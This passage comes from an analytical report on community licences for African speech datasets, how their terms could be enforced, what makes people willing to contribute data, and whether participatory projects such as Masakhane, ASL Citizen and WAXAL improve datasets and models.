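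The dataset, Maseno Centre for Applied Artificial Intelligence's *DhoNam* (2025), holds 51 hours of speech from 59 people reading sentences in Dholuo, which four to five million people speak, mostly in western Kenya. Community representatives chose NOODL after legal researchers explained the alternatives. This process was better than usual, since Okorie found at a workshop that many African language researchers used open licences without fully understanding them.

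But the terms published with the recordings are weaker than NOODL's. Users from developed countries are only "encouraged" to form partnerships that help Dholuo speakers, for example through learning apps, scholarships or jobs. Maseno names no sum, deadline or recipient, so a company would not know what it owed and could claim that it owed nothing.

More people have adopted NOODL than Tarkowski thought. Mozilla Data Collective, the platform that hosts the Dholuo recordings, lists at least eight NOODL datasets, six with release dates before his assessment. The earliest, the Institute of African Digital Humanities' *Bomitaba-TTS-Dataset* (2025), came out eight days before the Dholuo one and covers a Bantu language spoken in the Congo. However, the same institute supplied six of the eight, so only three organisations are known to have used the licence.

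Some publishers using the NOODL licence have added terms that conflict with it. NOODL lets users modify data, but the Institute of African Digital Humanities' *Lingala-TTS-Dataset* (2026) is for research only and bans derivative works without the owner's permission. The institute recorded one man and one woman to help people develop synthetic voices in Lingala. However, it also forbids models that imitate either speaker, which a voice trained on these recordings would almost certainly do. Amara Hub's *DataTrust Africa* (2026) puts clips of Ugandan radio under NOODL for non-commercial use, but the broadcasters still own the original audio, so a careful user would want to know whether they had agreed to this.

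Even a clearly defined benefit is hard to collect when developers can get similar data for free. Mozilla's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 23.0* offers 120 hours of Dholuo under CC0, although reviewers have validated only 30 of them. Google's *Introducing WAXAL* announces another open collection that includes Dholuo. Google says the partners who collected the data still own it, but ownership gives them little bargaining power once anyone can use the data under an open licence. NOODL should provide more bargaining power for Bomitaba data, because developers would find few substitutes, but fewer companies are likely to want it.

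### Why China counts as a developing country

NOODL's dividing line also puts Chinese companies on the favoured side, which Tarkowski criticises because some of the largest AI developers are Chinese. The World Bank updates its list every July. Its *Who moves up and why?* (2026) lists six countries that moved up a group this year, none to high-income. China therefore stays on the favoured side until at least the end of June 2027.

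China may soon stop counting as a developing country. Human Progress' *China Nearly Enters the World Bank's High-Income Group* puts its national income at $14,230 per person, only $145 below the high-income threshold. In *High-income status seen around corner* (Zhou and Ouyang, 2026), a Chinese government economist says the country will probably cross the threshold within one or two years. But CIPIT explains that when a country stops counting as developing, its users have five years to comply before they become liable. If China crossed the threshold in July 2027, its companies might owe nothing until 2032.

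National income per person is a poor guide to what a data user can afford. Panama is on the World Bank's high-income list, so a small Panamanian university would owe a benefit for data that a large Chinese technology company could use for free. A threshold based on the user's revenue would address the complaint about unequal resources much better. Okorie and Omino accept that geography is only one way to decide who owes a benefit, and suggest that some kinds of data may need different terms.

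### Esethu's licence and its first dataset

Researchers at Lelapa AI, a South African company, wanted their Esethu licence to treat African companies differently from others. They also drew on the Māori licences that Taiuru adapted from Te Hiku's. Anyone can use Esethu data for non-commercial purposes under a standard Creative Commons share-alike licence. Commercial users need a separate agreement and must pay a fee, but African companies are exempt from the fee.

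Rajab and colleagues found it hard to decide which companies are African. They settled on those with their registration and headquarters in an African country, plus those elsewhere whose largest shareholding is African. A Nairobi company owned entirely by American investors would therefore pay nothing. Still, Esethu deals with China more sensibly than NOODL does, and it is easier on foreign universities:

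| User | CC BY | NOODL | Esethu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan start-up | Free | Free, but possibly unable to sell in developing countries | Needs an agreement, but pays no fee |
| Chinese AI company | Free | Same terms as the Kenyan start-up | Pays a fee for commercial use |
| American university doing research | Free | Owes a benefit | Free |
| American AI company | Free | Owes a benefit | Pays a fee for commercial use |

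These differences create a problem for anyone, including African developers, who wants to merge data from several African languages. NOODL and Esethu each require people who share an adapted dataset to keep similar terms, so one merged dataset probably could not satisfy both. Okorie and Omino acknowledge that new licences add to the confusion and call for tools that show which licences are compatible.

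The first Esethu dataset is in isiXhosa, which about eight million South Africans speak as a first language. Lelapa AI and the transcription company Way With Words paid eight people to read articles from a government magazine aloud, producing ten hours of speech. Rajab and colleagues then fine-tuned a Meta speech recogniser on nearly eight hours from four of the readers and tested it on 40 minutes from two others.

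Fine-tuning lowered the word error rate from 35.6% to 31.0%, removing about one error in eight. This is only weak evidence of how much the data would help isiXhosa speakers in general, because a different pair of readers could have produced a noticeably different result, and a magazine read aloud is much easier to transcribe than conversation. The result still suggests that the recordings are usable for training, which the experiment was meant to check.

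### Can licence fees pay for growth?

Under Esethu, licence fees must pay for more data, which should attract more fees. Rajab and colleagues project that the isiXhosa dataset could grow this way from 10 hours to 893 in a year and support four full-time transcribers. They assume that monthly revenue starts at 1% of what the original dataset cost, and that it grows by 20% each quarter. Total revenue for the year, as a share of the original cost, would then be:

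3 × (1% + 1.2% + 1.44% + 1.728%) ≈ 16.1%

The original cost covered ten hours, so 16.1% of it would pay for about 1.6 more. The projection requires 883 more hours, about 550 times as many. Even if revenue grew by 20% every month instead of every quarter, it would pay for only about four hours. If it grew quarterly but also rose in proportion to the size of the dataset, it would pay for about 1.7 hours.

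The projection of 893 hours is a poor basis for planning a dataset, because reaching it would take at least one big change that the published assumptions don't include. The cost of an hour of speech could fall by more than 99%, perhaps because volunteers did nearly all the work. Monthly licence revenue could start at more than five times the original cost. Or a funder could pay for almost everything, but then the licence would have little to do with the growth. Rajab and colleagues also describe the increase as roughly fiftyfold, but growth from 10 hours to 893 is about 89-fold.

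The rule on spending is more convincing because it is in a contract. All proceeds go to one of the two parties, which may use them only to create more datasets, in isiXhosa unless the parties agree on another African language. Speakers could therefore gain paid work and better technology, but not a share of the fees.

Rajab and colleagues describe Esethu as a way for communities to keep ownership and make decisions, but the contract extracts they publish don't give speakers a vote on who gets a licence, what it costs or which language benefits. The two parties to the contract seem to make those choices. A restriction on spending protects speakers from a steward who would keep the money, but it doesn't give them a say in decisions.

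### Enforcing a licence

A licence only gives permission. Okorie and Omino quote a 17th-century English judgment that a licence "only makes an action lawful, which without it had been unlawful". If a company can already lawfully copy recordings to train a model, as it perhaps can in the United States under fair use, it doesn't need the licence and can ignore its conditions. The community then has to rely on something other than copyright.

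A contract can fill much of this gap, because a company that signs one has to keep its promises even if copyright does not protect the data. The contract could set a price, let the steward inspect training records and specify which country's courts will hear a dispute. But it binds only those who sign it, so if a user leaks the recordings, the steward cannot enforce the contract against another company that finds them.

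Contracts therefore work best when the steward controls who gets the data. Mozilla Data Collective checks the identity of people who access datasets and makes them accept a binding contract. This is less convenient than an open download, but the difference is modest for NOODL because users in rich countries are already supposed to contact the provider.

The steward also has to detect breaches of the terms. If a commercial recogniser becomes good at Dholuo, its developer could have trained it on the NOODL recordings, the CC0 ones, Google's or its own. Technical tests for telling which are not yet much help. In the unlearning experiment on 100 English speakers, the attack on the original model did only somewhat better than guessing, and it relied on the model's internal activity, which a company can keep private.

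A steward could plant evidence in the data instead, such as an invented place name with an odd spelling. If a company's speech recogniser later spelled the name the same way, that would be a strong clue that it had been trained on the data. But a few clips containing the name could easily leave no trace in a model trained on thousands of hours of speech, and a larger number would spoil the data for honest users. Okorie and Omino concede that a provider may be unable to trace people who break the terms. They propose that governments set and enforce a standard for how AI developers use other people's datasets.

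If Maseno caught an American company using its recordings without providing a benefit, it could sue in the United States and pay American lawyers, or sue in Kenya and then try to get the judgment enforced abroad. Either would be expensive for a university centre. Maseno would also have to prove what it had lost, which is difficult when it gives the data away to most of the world and has never set a price for everyone else. A published fee, such as $20,000, would at least give a court a figure to start from.

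NOODL's penalty is mild. A user who breaks the terms loses the right to use the data but, according to CIPIT, can regain it by correcting the violation within 30 days. If that only means paying the original fee, a company that expects a 10% chance of being caught would pay, on average, a tenth as much by ignoring the licence as by complying. Charging late payers a higher fee would reduce this incentive. The licence should also state whether a company that loses its rights must stop using models it has already trained.

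Some companies will respect the terms without a lawsuit because their lawyers avoid data with disputed conditions, but they may do so by not using the data at all. The community then keeps control of its recordings but gets no payment, and the company's speech recogniser continues to fail the community's speakers. Clear prices and a named contact would make it easier for such companies to pay for the data instead.

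No payment under either licence appears to be documented, in money or in kind. Rajab and colleagues project revenue from Esethu but report none, and Tarkowski gives no example of a company providing a benefit under NOODL. The eight isiXhosa readers were paid for making the recordings, not from licence fees. Both licences are young, and the Dholuo dataset is less than a year old, so companies may still start to pay. For now, a project that wants speakers to earn something should budget for their pay when making the dataset and not rely on later licence fees.

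## What makes people willing to contribute their data?

Licences and contracts only partly protect contributors, because a steward can't detect every breach or afford to sue over each one. Anyone who records their voice for a dataset therefore has to put some trust in the people who collect the recordings.

### Trust and trustworthiness

The philosopher Annette Baier distinguishes trust from mere reliance in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). Kant's neighbours relied on his regular habits to tell the time. If he had slept in, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them. Trust means relying on someone's goodwill, which gives that person an opportunity to do harm. In her later lectures, *Trust*, Baier adds that people who trust also believe in the other person's competence. A well-meaning university would therefore still let its contributors down if it left its recordings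 on an unprotected server.

People can rely on a company without trusting it. A contributor may think a company cares nothing for people with Parkinson's but still expect it to keep its promises because it fears a lawsuit. This is why contract penalties are useful.

Baier also points out that people trust others with particular things. A babysitter who repaints the nursery purple has overstepped, even if he meant well. Researchers would make the same mistake if they collected voice recordings to improve dictation and then, with the best intentions, used them to detect early signs of dementia.

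Trust can also help people exploit each other, as Baier warns and the Havasupai discovered. Onora O'Neill, in *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, therefore rejects the common aim of increasing trust. She wants people to judge whether others are trustworthy, meaning competent, honest and reliable, and to trust only those who are.

If an advertising campaign makes a community feel better about "sharing data for AI", careless projects will recruit more people, as will careful projects. A high sign-up rate alone therefore doesn't make a data project a success.

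### Do people refuse, or does nobody ask them?

When a group is missing from research, many people assume its members distrust researchers. For Black Americans, the usual explanation is the Tuskegee syphilis study. From 1932 to 1972, US government researchers followed 399 Black men with syphilis, told them doctors were treating them for "bad blood", and withheld penicillin when it became available. According to *Minority Participation in Health Research* (2005), 28 of the men died directly of syphilis and 40 of their wives caught it.

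Wendler, Kington and colleagues (2005), in *Are Racial and Ethnic Minorities Less Willing to Participate in Health Research?*, checked the assumption against what people did when researchers invited them. They searched for published health studies that gave consent rates by race or ethnicity and found 20, covering more than 70,000 people, most of them in the United States. These are the shares who agreed:

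| Type of research | Studies | Black | Hispanic | White, non-Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews and surveys | 3 | 82.2% | 86.1% | 83.5% |
| Clinical trials | 10 | 45.3% | 55.9% | 41.8% |
| Surgical trials | 7 | 65.8% for all minorities together | (included at left) | 47.8% |

Only the higher rate among Hispanic people in clinical trials was statistically significant. Invitations were much less equal. One trial of surgery for angina, a type of chest pain, invited 2,065 white people and only 30 from all minorities combined. Wendler and colleagues would have expected about 356, based on minorities' share of the population. Even if all 30 had agreed, they would have made up less than 4% of the participants.

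Wynia and Gamble (2006), in *Mistrust among Minorities and the Trustworthiness of Medicine*, objected that most of the 70,000 people had only been asked to take part in surveys, where consent rates rarely differ much by race. The trials were small and differed widely, and one of the largest was designed to appeal to minority patients. They also argued that the people who distrust medicine most may never visit a clinic, so researchers never ask them.

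In their *Authors' Reply* (2006), Wendler and Emanuel answered that they had measured behaviour, not attitudes. They agreed that pooling such different studies reveals little, but argued that the differences between them count against the idea that minorities are consistently less willing to take part. This narrower claim seems right, and it is enough to show that a recruiter shouldn't blame distrust before checking who was invited.

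Other evidence is mixed. Medscape's *Most cancer patients would join a clinical trial if offered the chance* reports on 13 studies in which 58.4% of Black patients and 55.1% of white patients agreed to join, not a significant difference. But in *Disparities in awareness of and willingness to participate in cancer clinical trials*, a small survey of cancer survivors, 27% of Black respondents said they would ever join a trial, compared with 69% of white respondents. *Racial Climate on Willingness to Participate in Clinical Research* found a smaller gap for studies that involve taking medicine, with 58% of Black and 65% of white participants willing. Willingness probably depends a good deal on what the study involves and who is asking.

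### What the Tuskegee study did to trust

People can be afraid of research and still be willing to take part. *The Tuskegee Legacy Project* (2006) surveyed 1,133 adults in four American cities. Black respondents were 1.8 times as likely as white respondents to have a higher fear of taking part in research, but they said they were just as willing to do it. Claudio (2007), in *Environmental Justice*, reports that only about 30% of all respondents were willing.

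That is lower than the consent rates in the clinical trials, perhaps because people are warier of "research" in general than of a request from a particular doctor. O'Neill makes a similar point about opinion polls. If a pollster asks whether you trust schoolteachers, a sensible answer is "To do what?" She might trust a teacher to teach children to read but not to drive the school minibus. A survey that asks whether people trust AI companies with their data has the same problem.

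Katz, Jean-Charles and colleagues (2009), in *Identifying the Tuskegee Syphilis Study*, telephoned 1,162 adults in New York, Baltimore and San Juan to test how many knew about the Tuskegee study. When interviewers asked about abuses in medical research without naming Tuskegee, 11.5% of Black respondents gave an answer that identified it, and some of those answers were vague. When interviewers named the study, 37.1% could describe it, though many had the facts wrong.

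Katz and colleagues conclude that knowledge of Tuskegee is unlikely to have much effect on recruitment today. This is plausible, but only about half of the people they tried to reach took part, and those who refused may have been the most distrustful. People can also learn to be wary of doctors from their parents without knowing where that wariness came from. Katz and colleagues also warn against assuming that a community knows whatever its leaders know. This warning is more useful to a developer, because a leader who brings up Tuskegee in a meeting may not be describing what worries most members.

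The Tuskegee scandal may have done more damage outside research. In *Tuskegee and the Health of Black Men*, Alsan and Wanamaker (2016) compared older Black men with other groups living at different distances from the Tuskegee study's victims, before and after the study became public in 1972. Any effect of the disclosure should have been largest among older Black men living closest to the victims, and in that group they found more distrust of medicine, fewer visits to doctors and more deaths. They estimated that the disclosure reduced Black men's life expectancy at age 45 by up to 1.5 years, about 35% of the gap with white men in 1980.

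In *The Tuskegee Syphilis Experiment*, the economist Robert Kaestner (2024) reassessed the data and rejected the assumptions and methods behind the 1.5-year estimate. He found no credible evidence that the Tuskegee study had increased deaths among Black men. The estimate is therefore too contested to use as a measure of the harm a betrayal causes.

### How far this applies to AI data

The finding about invitations probably carries over best to AI data. A developer that recruits through its own app will mostly reach people the app already works for. Someone whose speech the app never recognises has probably stopped using it, much as Wynia and Gamble's distrustful patients stay away from the clinic. Recruiting through patient organisations, as the Speech Accessibility Project did, helps reach such people.

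Consent rates from medical trials are a less reliable guide to whether people will contribute data. A patient may join a trial to get treatment or see a doctor, especially in a country without guaranteed health care. Reading sentences into a phone offers no comparable benefit, but it also carries no physical risk. And when a project recruits by open invitation, nobody knows how many people saw the invitation and ignored it, so there is no consent rate to compare.

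Research on donated blood and tissue is a closer match, because laboratories can store samples and reuse them for years. *Scoping Review of Barriers and Facilitators to Recruitment of Black People* covers studies of why Black people with cancer do or don't give samples. Participants worried that researchers were unclear about how they would use the samples, and that drug companies gained too much from them. In one study, most Black patients feared that someone would disclose their health information and endanger their jobs or insurance, even after assurances of protection. Someone whose voice reveals Parkinson's could reasonably have all these worries.

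Some people haven't formed a view because nobody has approached them. In *Enhancing the Participation of African Americans in Health-Related Genetic Research*, about half of the respondents who had never taken part in health research were willing to, and 149 people said nobody had ever asked them.

### What voice contributors say

The Speech Accessibility Project published short interviews with 12 residents of a Delaware care facility who had recorded their voices for it. Ten mentioned helping other people. Jamie Kearns, for whom Siri only sometimes works, hoped the project could make it better "for all of us". Mike Luternau wanted devices to understand him so that he could do things on his own. Only one, Julie Jordan, gave earning money as a reason, and she also wanted to help people.

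These answers are believable, but the project chose to publish them, and they come only from people who agreed to take part. They would not include anyone who refused because Amazon was paying for the project. Research on speech recognition and African American English also leans towards engineering. Of the 44 papers that Cunningham and colleagues reviewed, 31 came from machine learning and language processing, and only 11 from human-computer interaction. Their review found a gap in research on how communities could govern the technology.

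Other groups have their own fears, such as queer speakers' fear of being outed. A project team can address these fears only if it asks about them before collecting data.

### Common Voice

Mozilla's Common Voice is the largest test of whether people will donate recordings of their voices for anyone to use. Volunteers read sentences aloud, and Mozilla releases the recordings under CC0.

Early on, the team took paper mock-ups of a sentence-reading tool and a voice-driven dating app onto the streets of Taipei. According to Built In's *Inside the Crowdsourced Quest for Inclusive Voice AI*, people were willing to contribute because they wanted speech technology to serve more kinds of people, not because the app excited them.

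Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla Data Collective Redefines How AI Data Is Created, Shared* (2025) reports more than 30,000 hours of speech in 300 languages. It gives the number of contributors as over a million in one place and 750,000 in another, but both figures work out to an average of about two minutes of speech per person. This is excellent evidence that huge numbers of people will do a small favour for a non-profit, but weaker evidence that they would give hours of their time or contribute anything to a company.

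Developers have used Common Voice to build some things an altruistic volunteer would hope for, such as translation software for doctors and patients, and a chatbot that helps women in the Democratic Republic of Congo understand their land rights. But its CC0 terms give the largest AI companies the same permission to use the data.

According to SiliconANGLE's *Mozilla Data Collective seeks to build AI's data economy around trust* (2026), communities that had contributed eagerly began asking who profits from open data as generative AI grew. Some still preferred fully open licences, while others wanted transparency, control or payment. Emmanuel Ngué Um, who speaks the Cameroonian language Basaa, told Mozilla that he welcomed the benefits of AI but wanted "fair collaboration" between those who provide data and those who build services.

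This account comes largely from E.M. Lewis-Jong, who used to direct Common Voice and now runs Mozilla Data Collective, the platform where owners set their own terms. Lewis-Jong knows the contributors well but also has a reason to stress demand for an alternative. Neither source reports how many contributors hold each view.

Mozilla kept its promises to its volunteers, but CC0 made them depend on the goodwill of every future user, including companies that had promised them nothing. A volunteer could therefore be right to trust Mozilla and still dislike how others used the data.

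Communities can now choose other terms for new datasets, but the Open Source Initiative's *Beyond Extraction*, a summary of a talk about the platform, confirms that Common Voice itself remains under CC0. Nobody can undo an open release, so a project planning one should ask volunteers whether they would still take part if the data were used by the person or group they would like least.

### Signs that a project deserves trust

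O'Neill trusts the shop where she buys her socks because it accepts returns without asking questions. This makes the shop vulnerable to her, which she considers very good evidence that it is trustworthy. A data project can likewise make itself vulnerable to contributors by giving them some power over it. A statement of values is much weaker evidence, since a dishonest project can easily publish the same one.

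A working way to withdraw data is the closest equivalent to returning the socks. Researchers have tested its technical side more than the other signs, through the experiments on retraining and unlearning. Contributors can also check part of it themselves by withdrawing a recording and seeing whether it disappears from the next release.

Some projects, such as Howard University's, use independent stewardship, but they differ from other projects in too many other ways to isolate its effect. Independence from companies is not enough either, since the researchers who reused Havasupai blood samples worked at a public university.

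A published record of uses would let contributors see what became of their recordings. O'Neill, in *What makes a Good Auditor?*, argues that such evidence helps only if non-experts can understand it. She thinks doctors may earn less trust by handing patients incomprehensible consent forms than by giving them a simple, honest account. For a speech dataset, a good record might be a single page listing who received the recordings, for what purpose, and which requests the steward refused.

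A project shows that it expects to keep its word when it accepts penalties for breaking it, provided that contributors can trigger those penalties. Lewis-Jong told SiliconANGLE that Mozilla Data Collective will not be allowed to continue if it misses its mission targets. That would reassure contributors more if they judged whether it had met those targets. Mozilla Foundation's announcement also lists watermarks, tags that identify individual users, and legal remedies against misuse, but reports no tests of how well these work.

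A project could test how these signs affect willingness by randomly varying its invitations, for example by describing the right to withdraw in only half of them. But a false promise might attract as many people as a true one. A better experiment would describe several real projects, some careful and some careless, and measure whether the extra information helps people choose the careful ones.

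## Does participation improve datasets and models?

A project that gives contributors some power over it may deserve more trust, but its data won't necessarily be better. A company could hire fluent speakers through an agency, follow its own plan and still get excellent recordings.

In a participatory dataset, the people whom the data represents decide at least part of its design, collection or governance. People can be involved to different degrees:

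- Supplying data: they record, film or write what the project asks for.
- Annotating: they transcribe recordings, label pictures or correct a model's output.
- Co-designing: they help decide what to collect, which labels to use and how to test the result.
- Governing: they decide who may use the dataset and for what, or whether to make it at all.

A dataset is not participatory if people only supplied the data and made no decisions about it, though some projects use the word more loosely.

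Participation could improve the quality of the data, the performance of models trained on it, the benefit to contributors, or their power over later use. It can improve some of these without improving the others. For example, a community could help build an accurate speech recogniser and then have no say when a company uses it to monitor phone calls.

### How much do participants decide?

Te Hiku Media and Vavanagi govern their own data, but most projects that call themselves participatory offer much less. Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, reviewed 80 papers about such projects and interviewed 12 of the researchers who wrote them. They distinguished between consulting people, including them in discussions, collaborating with them and letting them own the process. Most projects only consulted:

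| What participants could do | Projects, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Influence the user interface | 80 |
| Take part more than once | 18 |
| Help shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Influence the model, such as its features or decision thresholds | 8 |
| Take part throughout the project | 3 |
| Rule out using AI | 0 |

The zero partly results from how the review chose its papers. If a community had persuaded a team not to use AI, there would probably have been no AI project to write about. The review also covers the design of AI systems in general, so it is only indirect evidence about datasets.

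In 74 of the projects, the leaders chose the participants. Some teams used stand-ins, such as company employees from the group in question or teachers playing the part of children. Others trained a model on people's stated preferences and let it vote on their behalf. One researcher who tried this found that people's priorities changed while they were stating them.

The researchers often wanted to do more but lacked the time, money or permission. One admitted that by "participatory" they often meant two hours, and argued that this was better than nothing.

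### Better data and better tests

Speakers of a language can catch errors that outsiders miss. The volunteers of Masakhane, a network that builds language technology for Africa, showed this early on. *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (Nekoto, Marivate and colleagues, 2020) describes how the network grew within a year to more than 400 participants from at least 20 countries. Anyone could join, and beginners got tutorials on training a translation model with free online computing. Participants chose the languages they cared about and published 46 benchmarks, each with a working model and its test scores. Most of the models translated from English into one of 39 African languages.

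Participants collected little of the training data. Most of the models were trained on JW300, an existing collection of texts translated for missionary purposes. But the network added people who could judge the output. In ten days, 11 volunteers corrected 707 translations, often with help from family or friends.

Their corrections showed that the automatic tests had overrated some models. Researchers often score translations with BLEU, which measures on a scale of 0 to 100 how closely the wording matches a human version. The Nigerian Pidgin model scored 23.3 on religious text but 3.0 on a survey about COVID-19, and the Hausa model fell from 41.1 to about 27. These drops are striking because the volunteers had edited the machine's own output, which should give a closer match than an independent translation. The Yoruba model did not do worse, scoring 85.9 on the survey. Two people who corrected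 the same Hausa translations agreed only moderately, so the individual scores are rough.

Masakhane's models are now mainly of historical interest, but its participatory approach spread. In *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation*, Marivate (2026) credits Masakhane with championing participatory research in the field and names MasakhaNER and AfriSenti among the notable datasets of the past decade.

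Masakhane also supported Swivuriso, a collection of about 3,000 hours of speech in seven South African languages. Each language had its own team, usually of three people, who wrote at least 2,000 questions directly in that language (Marivate, Olaleye and colleagues, 2025). The teams learned to ask questions that would get people talking, such as "What is your favourite fruit, and why?", and could change the topics to suit local life. About 2,350 people answered the questions and read prepared sentences aloud, mostly at home, for about an hour each.

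The prepared sentences came from magazines, Wikipedia and other existing sources, so Swivuriso allows a rough comparison between material that speakers created and material that software gathered. A recogniser fine-tuned on all the languages had a word error rate (WER) of 18.2% on the read sentences and 15.8% on the free answers, although read speech is normally easier to transcribe. Marivate and colleagues attribute this to faults in the gathered text. In one case the sentence on the screen was partly in English and the reader translated it into Zulu while speaking, so the recogniser's correct transcription was counted as wrong.

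This is decent evidence that the language teams' approach produced cleaner data, but it isn't conclusive, because paid staff who knew Zulu could have removed the English sentences too. Tshivenda showed the reverse pattern, with a word error rate of 6.7% on read sentences and 15.2% on free answers.

Participants can also change how a project collects data. The ORBIT dataset (Massiceti, Zintgraf and colleagues, 2021) contains 3,822 videos in which 77 blind and low-vision people filmed 486 of their own belongings, including keys, wallets and white canes. It is meant for apps that learn to recognise a user's things from a few examples. The team tested the collection procedure in extensive user studies and decided to ask for videos instead of photographs, because a blind person is more likely to get an object in frame with a moving shot, and filming takes less time than repeated attempts at a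 photograph.

The decision seems to have worked, since the object was in view for about 95% of the average video of a cluttered scene. The videos also have the blur and bad framing that a real app would have to handle. But the researchers still decided what counted as usable. They left 20 of the 97 people who sent in videos out of the main dataset because their contributions did not meet its requirements.

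In India, contributors to a dataset changed its categories. Tattle Civic Tech works with people who have experienced online abuse, or who work with victims, to make datasets for detecting it. For *Can Data Work be Reparative?* (2026), Chandhiramowuli, Wang and Taylor followed two of Tattle's projects for eight months. One was a list of more than 650 slurs in Hindi, Tamil, Malayalam and Indian English. Contributors pointed out that some sexual slurs also demean sex work as a profession, and proposed "profession" as a new label. An annotator who could only choose from the existing labels could not have recorded this.

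The other project was a set of 2,000 Hindi prompts for testing whether language models respond safely to hate and sexual crimes. The 23 contributors included social workers, journalists and psychologists. They argued that the topic of sexual crimes should be broadened to sexual violence, to include acts the law does not treat as crimes. The study describes how Tattle worked but does not test whether its data improves content filters or language models.

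### Better models

Deaf signers and researchers contributed to one of the largest reported improvements in a model. Desai, Berger and colleagues (2023) wanted to build a practical dictionary that signers and learners could search by making a sign to a webcam. Their dataset, *ASL Citizen*, contains 83,399 videos of 2,731 signs in American Sign Language (ASL). Deaf researchers worked on every part of the project, and recruits got the consent materials in ASL first. All 52 signers were deaf or hard of hearing.

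The largest earlier collection, WLASL, had 21,083 videos taken from the internet without consent. Its labels were inferred from English text in the videos, which made many of them wrong. ASL Citizen avoided the problem by showing each participant a sign and asking them to record their own version.

Earlier systems with vocabularies of 2,000 or more signs identified about 30% of signs correctly. A model trained on the ASL Citizen dataset identified 63% correctly, and the right sign was among its first ten suggestions 91% of the time. Its test was also harder, because the signers did not appear in its training data.

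It is hard to tell how much of this gain came from participation. ASL Citizen has more than two and a half times as many training videos as the largest earlier dataset, and Desai and colleagues found that its size contributed to the gain. The labels were better because participants copied a known sign, but a company could have hired signers to do the same. The best evidence that participation helped here is the choice of task, since the planned use determined what kind of videos the project collected.

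The African speech corpus WAXAL raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. *WAXAL* (Diack, Nelson and colleagues, 2026) reports that five African universities and other organisations led the collection, with technical help from Google. For speech recognition, 5,021 people described pictures in their own words, in 19 languages. Local experts transcribed about 2,340 hours of this speech, and another 11,760 hours are untranscribed. When two transcribers worked on the same recording, they disagreed on only 4.8% of characters.

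Fine-tuning on this data lowered the average WER of all three recognisers that the team tested:

| Recogniser | WER before | WER after |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper (OpenAI) | 122.5% | 51.2% |
| Gemma 3n (Google) | 98.1% | 43.4% |
| MMS (Meta) | 51.2% | 42.3% |

(A WER can exceed 100% because a recogniser can output more words than the speaker said. The first figure for MMS excludes two languages it did not yet support.) The improvement carried over to recordings from other projects. On a collection in three East African languages, Gemma's WER fell from 96% to 41%.

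The best of these models still got more than four words in ten wrong, although this error rate overstates how much meaning readers lose. Diack and colleagues had another AI model rate how much of the meaning Gemma's transcripts preserved, and the average was 0.74 out of 1. Native speakers of Akan and Amharic gave broadly similar ratings to a sample of 99 transcripts.

These results are strong evidence that speech from the right people improves recognition, as the Speech Accessibility Project also found. They don't show that it matters who led the collection, because a contractor that recorded the same 5,021 people describing the same pictures might have produced the same improvement.

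Swivuriso's makers did compare their data with an older South African corpus called NCHLT, which consists of short sentences read aloud. They fine-tuned one copy of Whisper on each and tested both copies on both:

| Fine-tuned on | WER on Swivuriso | WER on NCHLT |
|---|---|---|
| Swivuriso | 24% | 29% |
| NCHLT | 71% | 14% |

The Swivuriso model performed far better on unfamiliar recordings, but that probably has more to do with unscripted speech than with participation. Both models trained on the same number of clips, but Swivuriso's clips are about five times as long on average, so its model probably also trained on much more speech.

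### What contributors got out of it

Higher accuracy helps contributors only if it improves something they use. In *A Cross-Community Agenda for Speech AI*, Teleki, Wenzel and colleagues (2026) stress that a community can be represented in a dataset without being served by a system. The tests above measured errors on recordings and videos, not whether a Deaf student could find a word faster or a blind person lost their keys less often.

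Contributors can also gain from the work itself. In a voluntary survey of Masakhane's participants, 86.5% said the community had helped them find mentors or collaborators, and more than ten went on to publish research. Unhappy volunteers may have left before the survey, but the publications are still a benefit that a $30 gift card doesn't provide.

ASL Citizen paid $30 in gift cards for every 300 videos. WAXAL's transcribers earned well above the local average. Tattle paid everyone in its Hindi project 1,200 rupees an hour (about $13.50), roughly ten times the usual rate for data work in India, and offered counselling because the material was distressing. It later shared out the money left in the budget, another 932 rupees per workshop. Most of the contributors the researchers interviewed were satisfied, and many said they cared more about the cause than the money. But one past contributor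 had turned down the project because the pay was too low, so asking only those who took part would have overstated satisfaction.

### Who controls later use

Participation has done least for power over later use. These are the roles that people had in each project, the outcomes the researchers measured and the terms on which others can use the data:

| Project | Role of community members or local partners | What researchers measured | Later use |
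|---|---|---|---|
| Masakhane | Chose languages, trained models, corrected translations | Translation quality, mentoring | Released publicly |
| Swivuriso | Wrote questions, recorded and checked speech | Error rates | Anyone who gives credit |
| WAXAL | Led collection and transcription | Agreement between transcribers, error rates | Anyone who gives credit |
| ORBIT | Tested the procedure, filmed and labelled objects | Video quality, object recognition | Public download |
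| ASL Citizen | Shaped the research, recorded signs | Accuracy | Under Microsoft's terms |
| Tattle | Wrote entries and prompts, changed categories | Contributors' experiences | Undecided for the slur list |

WAXAL's partners own the data they collected and can also offer it on other terms, but they cannot refuse a user they dislike because the dataset is released under an open licence, CC BY.

Swivuriso also uses CC BY, which is more surprising because its team included Chijioke Okorie, who designed the NOODL licence, and a co-founder of Lelapa AI, which created Esethu. The team chose CC BY for openness, while conceding that standard licences can undermine community ownership. They added a statement against uses such as voice cloning, but CC BY forbids extra legal restrictions, so the statement is probably a request that a company could ignore.

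Deaf people had a large part in making the ASL Citizen dataset, but according to *Studying and Mitigating Biases in Sign Language Understanding Models* (2024), Microsoft Research sets the licence terms for using it.

Open release can still serve contributors well. *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* (2025) reused 1,069 ORBIT clips to test a kind of AI that barely existed when people filmed them. Most of those people would probably approve, but it would have been hard to ask them because they had submitted their videos anonymously.

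Tattle has tried hardest to share control, but most contributors did not want it and saw licensing decisions as Tattle's job. Several were willing to let social media companies have the slur list for free if that helped even a little to protect women and queer people. One contributor, though, pressed for more independence and control. Some had more urgent worries, including journalists who had faced physical violence and wondered why anyone was working on online abuse.

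Chandhiramowuli and colleagues conclude that better data may prevent some future harm but can't by itself repair past neglect. Repair would require the people affected to have the power to hold technology companies to account. This seems right, and a dataset project can't give them that power on its own. The lead researcher helped run the Hindi project, so the study is well informed but not independent.

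### Costs and exhaustion

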